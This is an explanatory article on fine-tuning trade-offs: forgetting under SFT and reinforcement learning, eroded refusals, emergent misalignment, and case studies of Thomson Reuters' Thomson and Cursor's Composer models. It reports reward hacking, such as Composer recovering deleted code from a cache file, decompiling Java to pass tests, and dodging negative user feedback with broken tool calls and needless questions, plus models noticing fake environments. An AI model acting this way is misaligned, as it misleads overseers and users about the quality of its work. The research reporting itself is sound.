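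| Task with changed rules | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

This mainly tests transfer to a new variant rather than retention of unrelated skills. The fall to 1.3% also looks more like a rigid habit than lost knowledge of streets, since a model that always answers "north" will fail when the options are left and right. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading, tracing much of the failure to training on one fixed instruction template. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. Varying the wording of instructions in the training examples is the easier of these two changes for a company to make.

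Chen and colleagues tested retention directly by training models on one of three tasks (following precise instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle), then evaluating them on the other two, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. For SFT, they used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
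|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught the instruction-following task better but caused more forgetting in every row. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and in a model that controls a robot arm.

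### The KL account of forgetting

The central claim of *RL's Razor* is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's output probabilities on the new task, as measured by the KL divergence, regardless of the training method.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly, as in most language tasks. The KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and reinforcement learning, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the experiments with language models, KL explained 71%. If the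 rule holds, a company can measure KL on its lease questions to get a warning of forgetting, without testing every skill the model had.

According to the second part of the argument, reinforcement learning moves the model less because it only reweights answers that the model already gives. Take the three answers to the lease question again, with starting probabilities of 0.6 for sixty days, 0.3 for a plain ninety days and 0.1 for ninety days with the amendment. Suppose the checker accepts both ninety-day answers. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the starting model is log 2.5, or 0.92, and no policy that is always right can be closer. If the lawyers' examples always cite the amendment, SFT pushes towards the third answer alone, at a divergence of log 10, or 2.30. Both policies satisfy the checker, but SFT has moved more than twice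 as far. (If the lawyers really want the citation, that extra distance is worth paying for.)

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that repeated reweighting of this kind converges on the closest policy that is always right, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. It also uses the divergence weighted by the trained model's outputs, whereas the divergence weighted by the original model's outputs predicted forgetting best. The difference was small in the digit experiment, where the two versions explained 93% and 96% of the variation in forgetting, respectively.

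Two further experiments support the account. When the researchers used SFT with the correct digit labels closest to the network's existing outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on chemistry questions. The two that trained the model on its own answers caused little forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong answers, so the benefit seems to come from the on-policy data rather than the penalty.

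Other results fit less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation. For a small Qwen model learning general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier answers gave a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers gave a higher KL of 9.2 but a smaller drop of 11.9 points. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning had the larger KL but still retained more. A rising KL is therefore a reason to run more tests, but a low KL doesn't prove that the model has lost nothing.

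### Well-tuned SFT forgets much less

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach published the strongest challenge to the case against SFT, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argued that earlier comparisons had often used SFT settings that gained the last few points on the new task. They lowered the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update), so that the model took more and smaller steps.

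They returned to the worst case in Chen and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B learning general knowledge, and found that SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. With Qwen2.5-7B learning to use tools, the gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on the old ones. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate but couldn't reach the same gain with it, so the smaller batches may have made the difference. Poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain the forgetting, though, because Shenfeld and colleagues had varied both settings for *RL's Razor* and still found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL.

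Joshi and colleagues compared SFT mainly with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer without seeing the example. A slowly updated copy of the model, with the example in its prompt, then provides the target probabilities for each token of that answer. The training is on-policy but needs no reward. This table shows the largest gain each method achieved with a limit on the average drop across nine older abilities:

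| New task | SFT, drop up to 2 points | SDFT, drop up to 2 points | SFT, drop up to 3 points | SDFT, drop up to 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| US bar exam questions | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

SFT and SDFT give similar results on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SFT could gain 23.3 points only by losing 9.9 elsewhere, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The contract assistant's work is closest to the bar exam, so on-policy training may be worth the extra compute there. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although it can cause severe forgetting at high ones.

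Forgetting also depends on the source of the training examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both learned from a larger Qwen model's answers, and Gemma forgot far more. The Qwen model trained by SFT even beat the reinforcement-learning models on a science test outside its training. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most forgetting to tokens where the model assigns high probability to one continuation but the example contains another. Leaving those tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests. For the lease, however, this could exclude the one correction the company needs, such as "Ninety" where the model assigns high probability to "Sixty".

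Some SFT models still forget a great deal. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities across the fine-tuned models it examined. Large models can forget severely too, as both *RL's Razor* and Joshi and colleagues found in models with 14 billion weights.

On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting either. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reported that its method, SDPO, balanced learning and retention better than GRPO. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found that models trained with SDPO on a succession of tasks forgot more than those trained with GRPO and sometimes collapsed. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the teacher copy picks up the student's flaws and then reinforces them in the student. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a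 related weakness, because the successful attempts a policy trains on change as it improves. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that this shift can cause forgetting by itself, and that mixing earlier successful attempts back in reduces it.

### Losing refusals

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, so further training can weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the developers prohibited. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from before and after fine-tuning for harm, on a scale of 1 to 5. The system prompt was the same both times, so it couldn't account for the change.

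Fine-tuning on a very small number of deliberately harmful examples removed most of the safeguards in both models. Benign instruction datasets, such as Alpaca, also weakened them, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

Both models are old, but newer work has found similar results. Scores on refusal and jailbreak tests were among those that fell most in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT on long worked solutions could improve reasoning well beyond the training subject while safety got worse. Good results on general ability tests are therefore no evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

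An average can hide the problem. If a model loses 18 points on one refusal test and nothing on eight other tests, its average drop is 2 points, which would be within the stricter limit in the table above. The company should therefore set a separate limit for refusals.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have no obvious connection with the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, with some answers claiming that humans should be enslaved. This effect, which the researchers first reported in 2025, is usually called emergent misalignment.

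*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear in controls trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational material. Fine-tuning on code, even flawed code, is therefore not enough to explain it. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving the user something harmful that the user hasn't asked for.

Later studies confirmed the effect, but results differed greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. Misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a general alignment test. The paper suggests that providing insecure code without disclosing the flaws resembles deception more than other kinds of misconduct, which would explain the order of these increases. Its results for open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights were mixed,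 and it cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, perhaps partly because their alignment had more room to decline.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure code with training on matched secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code. GPT-4o scored the answers to eight open-ended questions, each asked 30 times, so the results show that the effect exists but give little indication of how often ordinary users would encounter it.

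Researchers haven't settled on a cause. One view is that the training erodes earlier safety training, which would make this a kind of forgetting. Another is that the model learns to play a different character. The educational control favours the second view, because simple erosion should depend less on why the user wanted the code. A company's own data could contain something similar, such as old letters written to hide an unfavourable clause from the other party. Nobody has shown that such letters would have the same effect, but removing them takes little effort.

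### Comparing the remedies

Thinking Machines Lab ran an experiment close to the contract company's situation. For Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, on internal company documents and measured both its knowledge of the documents and its ability to follow instructions:

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
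|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in chat data saved 34 points on instruction following but lost 7 points on knowledge. The chat answers came from Qwen3-8B itself and worked better than a larger model's answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show why mixing helps. If a share λ of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, the best fit gives that behaviour probability λ, which is zero when all the data is new. Real training is messier, and no mixture fully preserved Qwen3-8B's score.

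On-policy distillation repaired most of the remaining damage. The trained model answered general chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B, as teacher, assigned its own probability to each token. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the trained model's. If the trained model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the reward is log 0.2, or −1.61, and the token becomes less likely. The document score also rose, although this stage used no company documents.

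In the same experiment, low-rank updates (LoRA) helped less than their reputation suggests. The model trained with LoRA learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. A KL penalty also made little difference in Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Both methods may still help elsewhere, but a company shouldn't rely on either as its only protection.

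Chen and colleagues had more success with a simple change to SFT. At the start of each pass through the data, the model wrote a new set of answers, and they trained it on the correct ones. It learned the task as well as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. Training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. Renewing the answers requires a way to check them, which the company has for notice periods and clause numbers. Another remedy is open only to developers who pretrain their own models. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that including a small amount of specialist text in pretraining reduced forgetting during later fine-tuning.

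Adding safety examples is a special case of mixing in old data. The company could collect the original model's answers to a range of harmful and borderline requests, check them and add them to the training set. The chat-data result makes this promising, but that experiment didn't measure refusals. Too many refusals in the examples could make the assistant turn down legitimate work, such as a lawyer's question about how a fraudulent invoice scheme operated, so the company should test the assistant on both harmful and legitimate requests.

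Testing every setting on every old ability would take a lot of computation, and Joshi and colleagues found two ways to reduce it. They arrived at the same settings with three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and harmful requests, as with all nine. A step-by-step search for SFT settings needed four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but its choice for the bar exam scored 2.72 points below the best settings on gain and retention combined.

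## Legal research and software engineering: the methods combined

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, launched a language model called Thomson in August 2026. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 the same year. Both companies started from an open Chinese model and combined continued pretraining with several kinds of post-training. They also published results from intermediate stages, so readers can sometimes tell which method produced which gain.

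### Thomson's stages

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues) describes a large model built from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and a small one built from a 35-billion-weight Qwen. Both Qwen models could already follow instructions and reason. Thomson Reuters had first tried the simpler method of fine-tuning commercial models with LoRA, which improved performance on the target tasks but made other abilities worse, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026).

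The large model's training took about 88,000 GPU-hours, split very unevenly between the stages:

| Stage | What the model learned from | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Changing political values | Weight edits and rewritten answers | Under 1% |
| Continued pretraining | 200 billion tokens | 41% |
| Two DPO stages | Pairs of better and worse answers | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning on single steps | Judge models and programs | 17% |
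| Reinforcement learning on whole tasks | Scores for finished work | 40% |

A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London carried out the first stage because Qwen's answers on contested political topics reflected values the company did not want. The researchers compared the model's average internal activations on sensitive and neutral prompts. The difference gave a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour, and they edited the weights to remove it. They then trained the model with DPO on answers rewritten to fit a public set of principles, and named the result Snowdon.

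On a test of political balance, Snowdon scored about 75 points higher than Qwen, and its average on 18 general tests was within a point of Qwen's. But on a benchmark of long legal tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, Snowdon scored 56.3%, down from Qwen's 70.6%. The average did not reflect this serious loss because the 18 tests covered abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and comprehension, but not long research tasks.

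### Adding legal knowledge and merging

For continued pretraining, the team and its data partner, DatologyAI, cut a collection of more than 19 trillion tokens down to 200 billion. About a third came from the company's own documents, a third from synthetic rewrites of those documents, and a third from general text included to preserve the model's existing abilities. One rewrite turned a dense court opinion on prison transfers into a short lesson with the legal questions, the court's reasoning, and exercises with answers, a format closer to that of the later training data.

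The training still damaged the model's general abilities, so the team merged the new weights with the old ones:

merged weights = λ × (weights after training) + (1 − λ) × (weights before)

If training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.70 and λ is 0.3, the merged weight is 0.56. Chen and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of tokens and λ, then gave every merged model the same amount of post-training. Strong training followed by a small λ gave better results on both legal and general tests than shorter or gentler training, which also moves the weights less.

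LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs all reduced the damage, but they reduced the legal gains about as much. After post-training, none of those models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining. A merged model beat it in both law and general ability. All the models had the same post-training, so the merged model's result is the best evidence in the project that the 200 billion tokens were worth training on.

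### Two rounds of preference training

Thomson had no separate SFT stage, because SFT had quickly damaged general abilities in the team's experiments, even on varied data. The team added an SFT term to the DPO loss instead:

L = −log σ(β[h(chosen) − h(rejected)]) + α L_SFT(chosen)

Here h is the average over an answer's tokens of log(policy probability / reference probability). Ordinary DPO uses the sum, which depends on length. If every token has a log ratio of 0.01, the sum is 4 for a 400-token answer and 0.4 for a 40-token one, but the average is 0.01 for both. The team set α high for data with a strict right answer or format, and low or zero where the pairs differed mainly in style. With DPO alone, the chosen answer's probability can fall along with the rejected one's, and the SFT term also prevents this.

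Thomson's training therefore included imitation, but not as a separate stage. Li, Chen and colleagues (*LegalOne*, 2026) kept a separate SFT stage for their Chinese legal models, between further pretraining on about 100 billion tokens and reinforcement learning. Their SFT also had to teach the models to follow instructions, which Qwen3.5-397B could already do.

Thomson built many of its preference pairs from the company's archive. A model wrote a question that a passage from the archive could answer, and other models answered it without seeing the passage. A judge model that could see the passage then picked a better and a worse answer. This gave the company preference data based on an expert source without a lawyer having to read each pair.

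The team searched automatically for the best proportions of the datasets, using the small model to save money. The mixture that worked best on the small model did worse on the large one than the mixture people had chosen by hand, so the team had to finish the search on the large model. After the first DPO stage, scores rose by 5.6% on legal summarisation and 4.7% on legal reasoning, in relative terms, but fell by 2.9% on coding and 3.3% on writing.

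The second DPO stage taught the model to use the company's research system. There, a planner divides the question, researchers search the databases, another step condenses long documents, and a reporter writes the answer with citations. On a set of news questions, the original Qwen answered without using a tool in 81.4% of first research turns, and a typical such answer cited seven invented web addresses. By the end of the first DPO stage, the share of first turns without a tool call had fallen to 14.0%.

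To reduce it further, the team paired two continuations from the same point partway through a research task. In the chosen continuation the model searched, and in the rejected one it answered from memory. These pairs work much like process supervision because each label applies to a single decision.

In other pairs, the chosen summary was the more accurate one. One pair summarised an English practice note on McKenzie friends, lay people who help those without a lawyer in court. The rejected summary said that courts let them speak "in exceptional circumstances", a condition that is not in the note. It scored 0.71 for factuality, compared with 0.94 for the chosen summary.

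### A reward for claims that the sources support

Reinforcement learning used an algorithm related to GRPO that clips over the whole attempt instead of each token and has no KL penalty. The most important reward for legal research was factuality. A judge model split each report into claims and scored each one against the sources cited in the same paragraph, and the reward was the average score.

Suppose the contract assistant writes a memo on ending the warehouse lease:

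| Claim in the memo | What the judge finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The notice period is ninety days | The cited amendment supports it | 1.0 (entailed) |
| Notice must go by registered post to the landlord's agent | The cited clause requires registered post but mentions no agent | 0.5 (partial) |
| To end the lease on 31 December, the company must give notice by 2 October | No citation | 0.1 (uncited) |
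| The landlord may inspect the warehouse | The cited clause is about insurance | 0.05 (irrelevant) |
| The rent is fixed until the lease ends | The cited clause raises it in July | 0 (contradicted) |

The memo's reward is 1.65 / 5, or 0.33. The judge then checks whether any uncited or irrelevant claims follow from supported ones. The October deadline follows from the ninety-day period, so the deadline claim's score rises to 1.0 and the memo's reward rises to 0.51.

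These scores give the policy an incentive to guess at citations. An uncited claim scores 0.1. If a citation either supports the claim or is irrelevant, adding it raises the expected score whenever the chance of support is above about 5%. The policy could also raise its average by leaving out claims that are hard to support. The team used other rewards to counter such habits, including rewards for covering everything an expert's rubric required, citing authorities that exist, and citing a variety of sources.

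In the small model, supported claims rose from about 47% to 65% of all claims during the first stage of reinforcement learning. Uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%, and irrelevant ones from 19% to 14%. Chen and colleagues note that attaching a citation to an uncited paragraph is easy to learn, while choosing a relevant one is harder. Claims contradicted by the model's sources rose to 9% partway through the stage, then fell back to their starting level.

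### Expert standards and noisy judges

Legal drafting has no single right answer, so the team relied on rubrics for it. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, describes senior lawyers working on the rubrics full-time for months. Part of their contribution was commercial judgement. For example, an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) matters in most commercial agreements but is seldom the main issue in a confidentiality agreement. A model trained only on legal doctrine would flag the indemnity with equal urgency in both.

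For drafting and similar work, the judge gave scores from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria, and the team combined the scores with a geometric mean. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3, so fluent writing compensates less for a serious weakness.

A judge model may give the same draft different scores on different occasions. In training that compares several drafts, this noise can look like a difference in quality. The team tested each judge for it before use:

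1. Collect several drafts for each prompt and have the judge score every draft several times.
2. Measure how much the scores for the same draft vary. This is the noise.
3. Measure how much scores vary between drafts when each gets only one score, as in training. This is signal plus noise.
4. Divide the variance from step 3 by the variance from step 2 and subtract 1. The square root is the signal-to-noise ratio.

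If repeated scores of one draft have a variance of 0.01 and single scores of different drafts have a variance of 0.05, the ratio of real differences to noise is √(0.05/0.01 − 1), or 2, so the real differences are larger than the noise. If the variance between drafts were 0.012, the ratio would be only about 0.45.

Chen and colleagues found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, and used it to reject judges that were too noisy. But a high ratio doesn't mean the judge is right. A judge that always prefers the longest draft would pass easily, so the team still compared judges with experts.

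### From single steps to whole tasks

The first stage of reinforcement learning trained the policy on single steps, such as condensing a document or writing the report from evidence already found. The second trained it on the whole task. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same prompt, but in the full research system the planner, researchers and reporter each get a different prompt, which also varies from one attempt to the next. The team therefore trained one agent to do everything and then tested it in the full system.

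The training carried over to 45 research questions, on which factuality rose from 0.624 to 0.803 and completeness from 0.705 to 0.786, compared with the model before reinforcement learning. The trained model scored higher on factuality for 30 questions and lower for 15. Conciseness fell slightly, from 0.480 to 0.453. Experts often complained that all the models they tested were wordy, but they seldom considered this the most important fault.

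### Thomson compared with the original Qwen

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to how good the final model looks:

| Test | Original Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research, factuality | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Legal research, completeness | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Tax research, completeness | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Harvey's legal tasks | 70.6% | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Final contract review (ContractScrub) | 40.9% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
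| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 54.0% | 47.7% | 48.3% |

Thomson scored 12 points higher than Snowdon on legal factuality, but 2 points lower than the original Qwen. The later stages mostly repaired damage from the change of values, and the clear gains over Qwen were in completeness and long legal tasks. Performance on command-line tasks also fell in the first stage, and later training recovered little of that loss.

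The small model did better on factuality, scoring 0.84 as the original Qwen, 0.79 as Snowdon and 0.87 as Thomson. One plausible reason is that only the small model kept the factuality reward during whole-task training, but the two models also differed in other ways.

Almost all of the improvement in contract review came before any legal training. Changing the model's political values is very unlikely to have taught it to review contracts, so the change probably affected how it answered. Another experiment suggests that Qwen already had much of the ability. When the team had it write three answers and combine them into a fourth, its ContractScrub score rose by 12.4 points without any training.

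The same method raised Qwen's average over four groups of tests from 65.1% to 71.2%, while Thomson scored 71.9% with a single answer. The method therefore achieved much of the gain on those tests without training, at about four times the cost per question. It could be cheaper than training for a company with few questions to answer.

Kardos-Nyheim compares Thomson's factuality score of 0.83 with scores of 0.65 and 0.68 for two leading models that searched the open web. When Chen and colleagues gave every model the same research tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.82. Access to the legal databases probably explains a good part of the gap in Kardos-Nyheim's comparison.

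### The blind study with lawyers

Thirty-five attorney-editors compared Thomson's answers with those of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They also wrote the 3,035 tasks, 2,009 of which were legal. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models could search the web.

On legal tasks, the raters preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26% to 33%. They rated Thomson's answers as more complete and more useful, but about equally sound in law. Their preferences were more evenly split on general tasks, where in the closest comparison they chose Thomson 43% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 40%.

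The study compares whole systems, so the databases could account for Thomson's lead. To find out how much they mattered, the team also compared the full system with reduced versions of itself:

| Full system compared with | Tasks | Full system preferred | Tie | Reduced version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News search only | Legal | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| News search only | General | 32% | 28% | 39% |
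| Model without tools | Legal | 41% | 19% | 40% |
| Model without tools | General | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Removing the legal tools but leaving the news search made legal answers much worse. But the model with no tools did as well on legal tasks as the full system. This may be because a model trained to search will search the news for legal answers when it has no legal tools, and does worse than if it had relied on memory.

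These results suggest that the databases probably don't explain the whole lead. But the comparisons are only between Thomson and itself, so they don't show whether the model would beat its rivals without legal tools. The raters also judged usefulness in ordinary work, and a lawyer may not notice a bad citation without looking it up.

### What Thomson cost and how much it does

The final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000 in GPU time, about 1% of the project's total cost of about $40 million. That total includes staff, experts, infrastructure and earlier experiments. Lorica puts the core team at roughly 30 scientists and engineers, with more than 3,000 legal and tax experts elsewhere in the company.

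Thomson handles about 5% to 10% of the model use in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' assistant for lawyers. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reported at the launch that CoCounsel still relied mostly on Claude. In CoCounsel, Thomson mainly reviews large numbers of documents, such as the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. A specialised model suits this work because a small saving on each document adds up.

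### Composer: training inside the product

Cursor found rewards more easily, because a program can test code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued pretraining that model on data that was mostly code, added a short round of SFT, and then used reinforcement learning on many coding tasks.

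Cursor tested whether the extra pretraining helped by giving three versions of a smaller Qwen coding model different amounts of it, followed by the same SFT and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after SFT earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. As in the Thomson experiments, later training did not make the earlier stage unnecessary.

Cursor trained Composer with the same tools and instructions it would have in the editor. Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine with a full development environment, and Cursor kept a copy of its production servers running to support the tools. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Behaviour learned there might then not carry over to a real user's computer.

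Cursor changed GRPO by no longer dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose both attempts in a group of two solve the task, but one scores 1.00 and the other 0.99 because it took slightly longer. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if one had succeeded and the other had failed. Without the division, the advantages are 0.005 and −0.005.

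Thomson Reuters kept the division because its many kinds of task produced rewards on different scales. Keeping it made the company's test of noisy judges more important, because the division can also magnify random differences between the scores of equally good drafts.

### Rewards for behaviour

Cursor wanted its assistant to be pleasant and efficient as well as to write working code. It added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. During training, the model developed new bad habits. It began to put long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it used only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them when necessary.

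It also penalised effort, using this formula:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The input x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort subtract 2 points, while three more units after the first 99 subtract only about 0.3. This strongly encourages the policy to finish easy tasks quickly but lets it keep working on hard ones. One result was that the policy learned to make several tool calls at once.

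These are Composer 2's scores in Cursor's own setup, next to those of the model it started from:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% |

CursorBench shows the largest gain. Its tasks come from Cursor's own engineers. The requests are short and vague, and the median change is 181 lines of code. The benchmark is therefore closer to the product than public benchmarks are, but also closer to what Cursor trained for. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup, which would reduce Composer's gain to less than a point. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work well with Cursor's tools, which helps Cursor's customers but would not necessarily help elsewhere.

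Reinforcement learning raised both Composer's average score and its best score over several attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that in smaller models the average improved but the range of solvable problems shrank. Cursor thinks its result suggests that training did more than make known solutions more likely. The results may differ because Cursor's run was much larger than those in the earlier study and moved on to harder tasks over time, but Cursor did not test these explanations separately.

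### Text feedback at the point of error

A coding attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one reward at the end says little about any single decision. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct individual mistakes. Suppose the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message, and then finishes the task successfully. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor handles it like this:

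1. Find the turn with the mistake.
2. Insert a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools.
3. Calculate the model's token probabilities with the hint in place.
4. Train the model without the hint to match those probabilities, for that turn only.

If the model gives the missing tool a probability of 0.6, and the hint reduces this to 0.05, training moves the model's probability towards 0.05. The method resembles self-distillation (SDFT), with a hint in place of the example answer. It is also a form of process supervision, but the feedback shows the model what to do rather than only giving the step a low score. Cursor used it for coding style, communication and tool errors, alongside the usual reward for the whole task.

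Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 model as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the policy has to rebuild the feature so that the program's tests pass. As the policy improved, it found shortcuts. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents.

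Cursor has not published results with and without the text feedback, so it is unknown how much the feedback contributed to Composer 2.5's improvement. The model seems cheap to run. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the faster version of Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting in Anthropic's own coding tool.

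### Training on live user responses

Cursor has also trained Composer on how people use it. According to Daily Dose of DS, which dates the company's account of this training to March 2026, Cursor collects users' interactions with the current model and turns them into rewards, based for example on whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied reply. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if it passes. Cursor says each cycle uses billions of tokens and can produce a new version every five hours.

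This keeps the training data on-policy and removes the difference between simulated and real users. The gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, users kept edits 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

The policy also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. It sometimes did this by making broken tool calls, and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Users' behaviour, like the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update, is a proxy for quality, and a developer may keep an edit that contains a hidden bug. Live feedback therefore works best alongside tests that don't depend on the user noticing a mistake.

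### Other specialised models of 2026

Harvey launched its legal model, Tenet, the day before Thomson came out. According to The Next Web, Harvey built Tenet by post-training Moonshot's Kimi K3. Lorica describes similar projects outside law. ByteDance trained Valley3 for online shopping, Cisco continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on cybersecurity text, and Reddit adapted an Amazon model for moderation.

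C3 AI, which sells business software, trained its own model because its programming system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed only 11% of its internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60%, but an answer then took around two minutes. Like Thomson Reuters and Cursor, C3 AI uses its own model for some work and lets customers use others.

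### Which method produced which gain

Thomson Reuters wanted a specialist that kept its general abilities, so it merged weights, mixed in general data and tested broadly. Cursor specialised entirely in coding and could accept losses elsewhere. Both trained with the product's own tools, and both added feedback on single decisions to the reward for the whole task. The evidence for the individual methods varies in strength:

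| Result | Evidence | Where the credit belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Better legal and general scores after merging | Comparison with the same post-training but no continued pretraining | Continued pretraining and merging together |
| Higher scores in legal summarisation and reasoning | Tests before and after the first DPO stage | DPO with its added SFT term |
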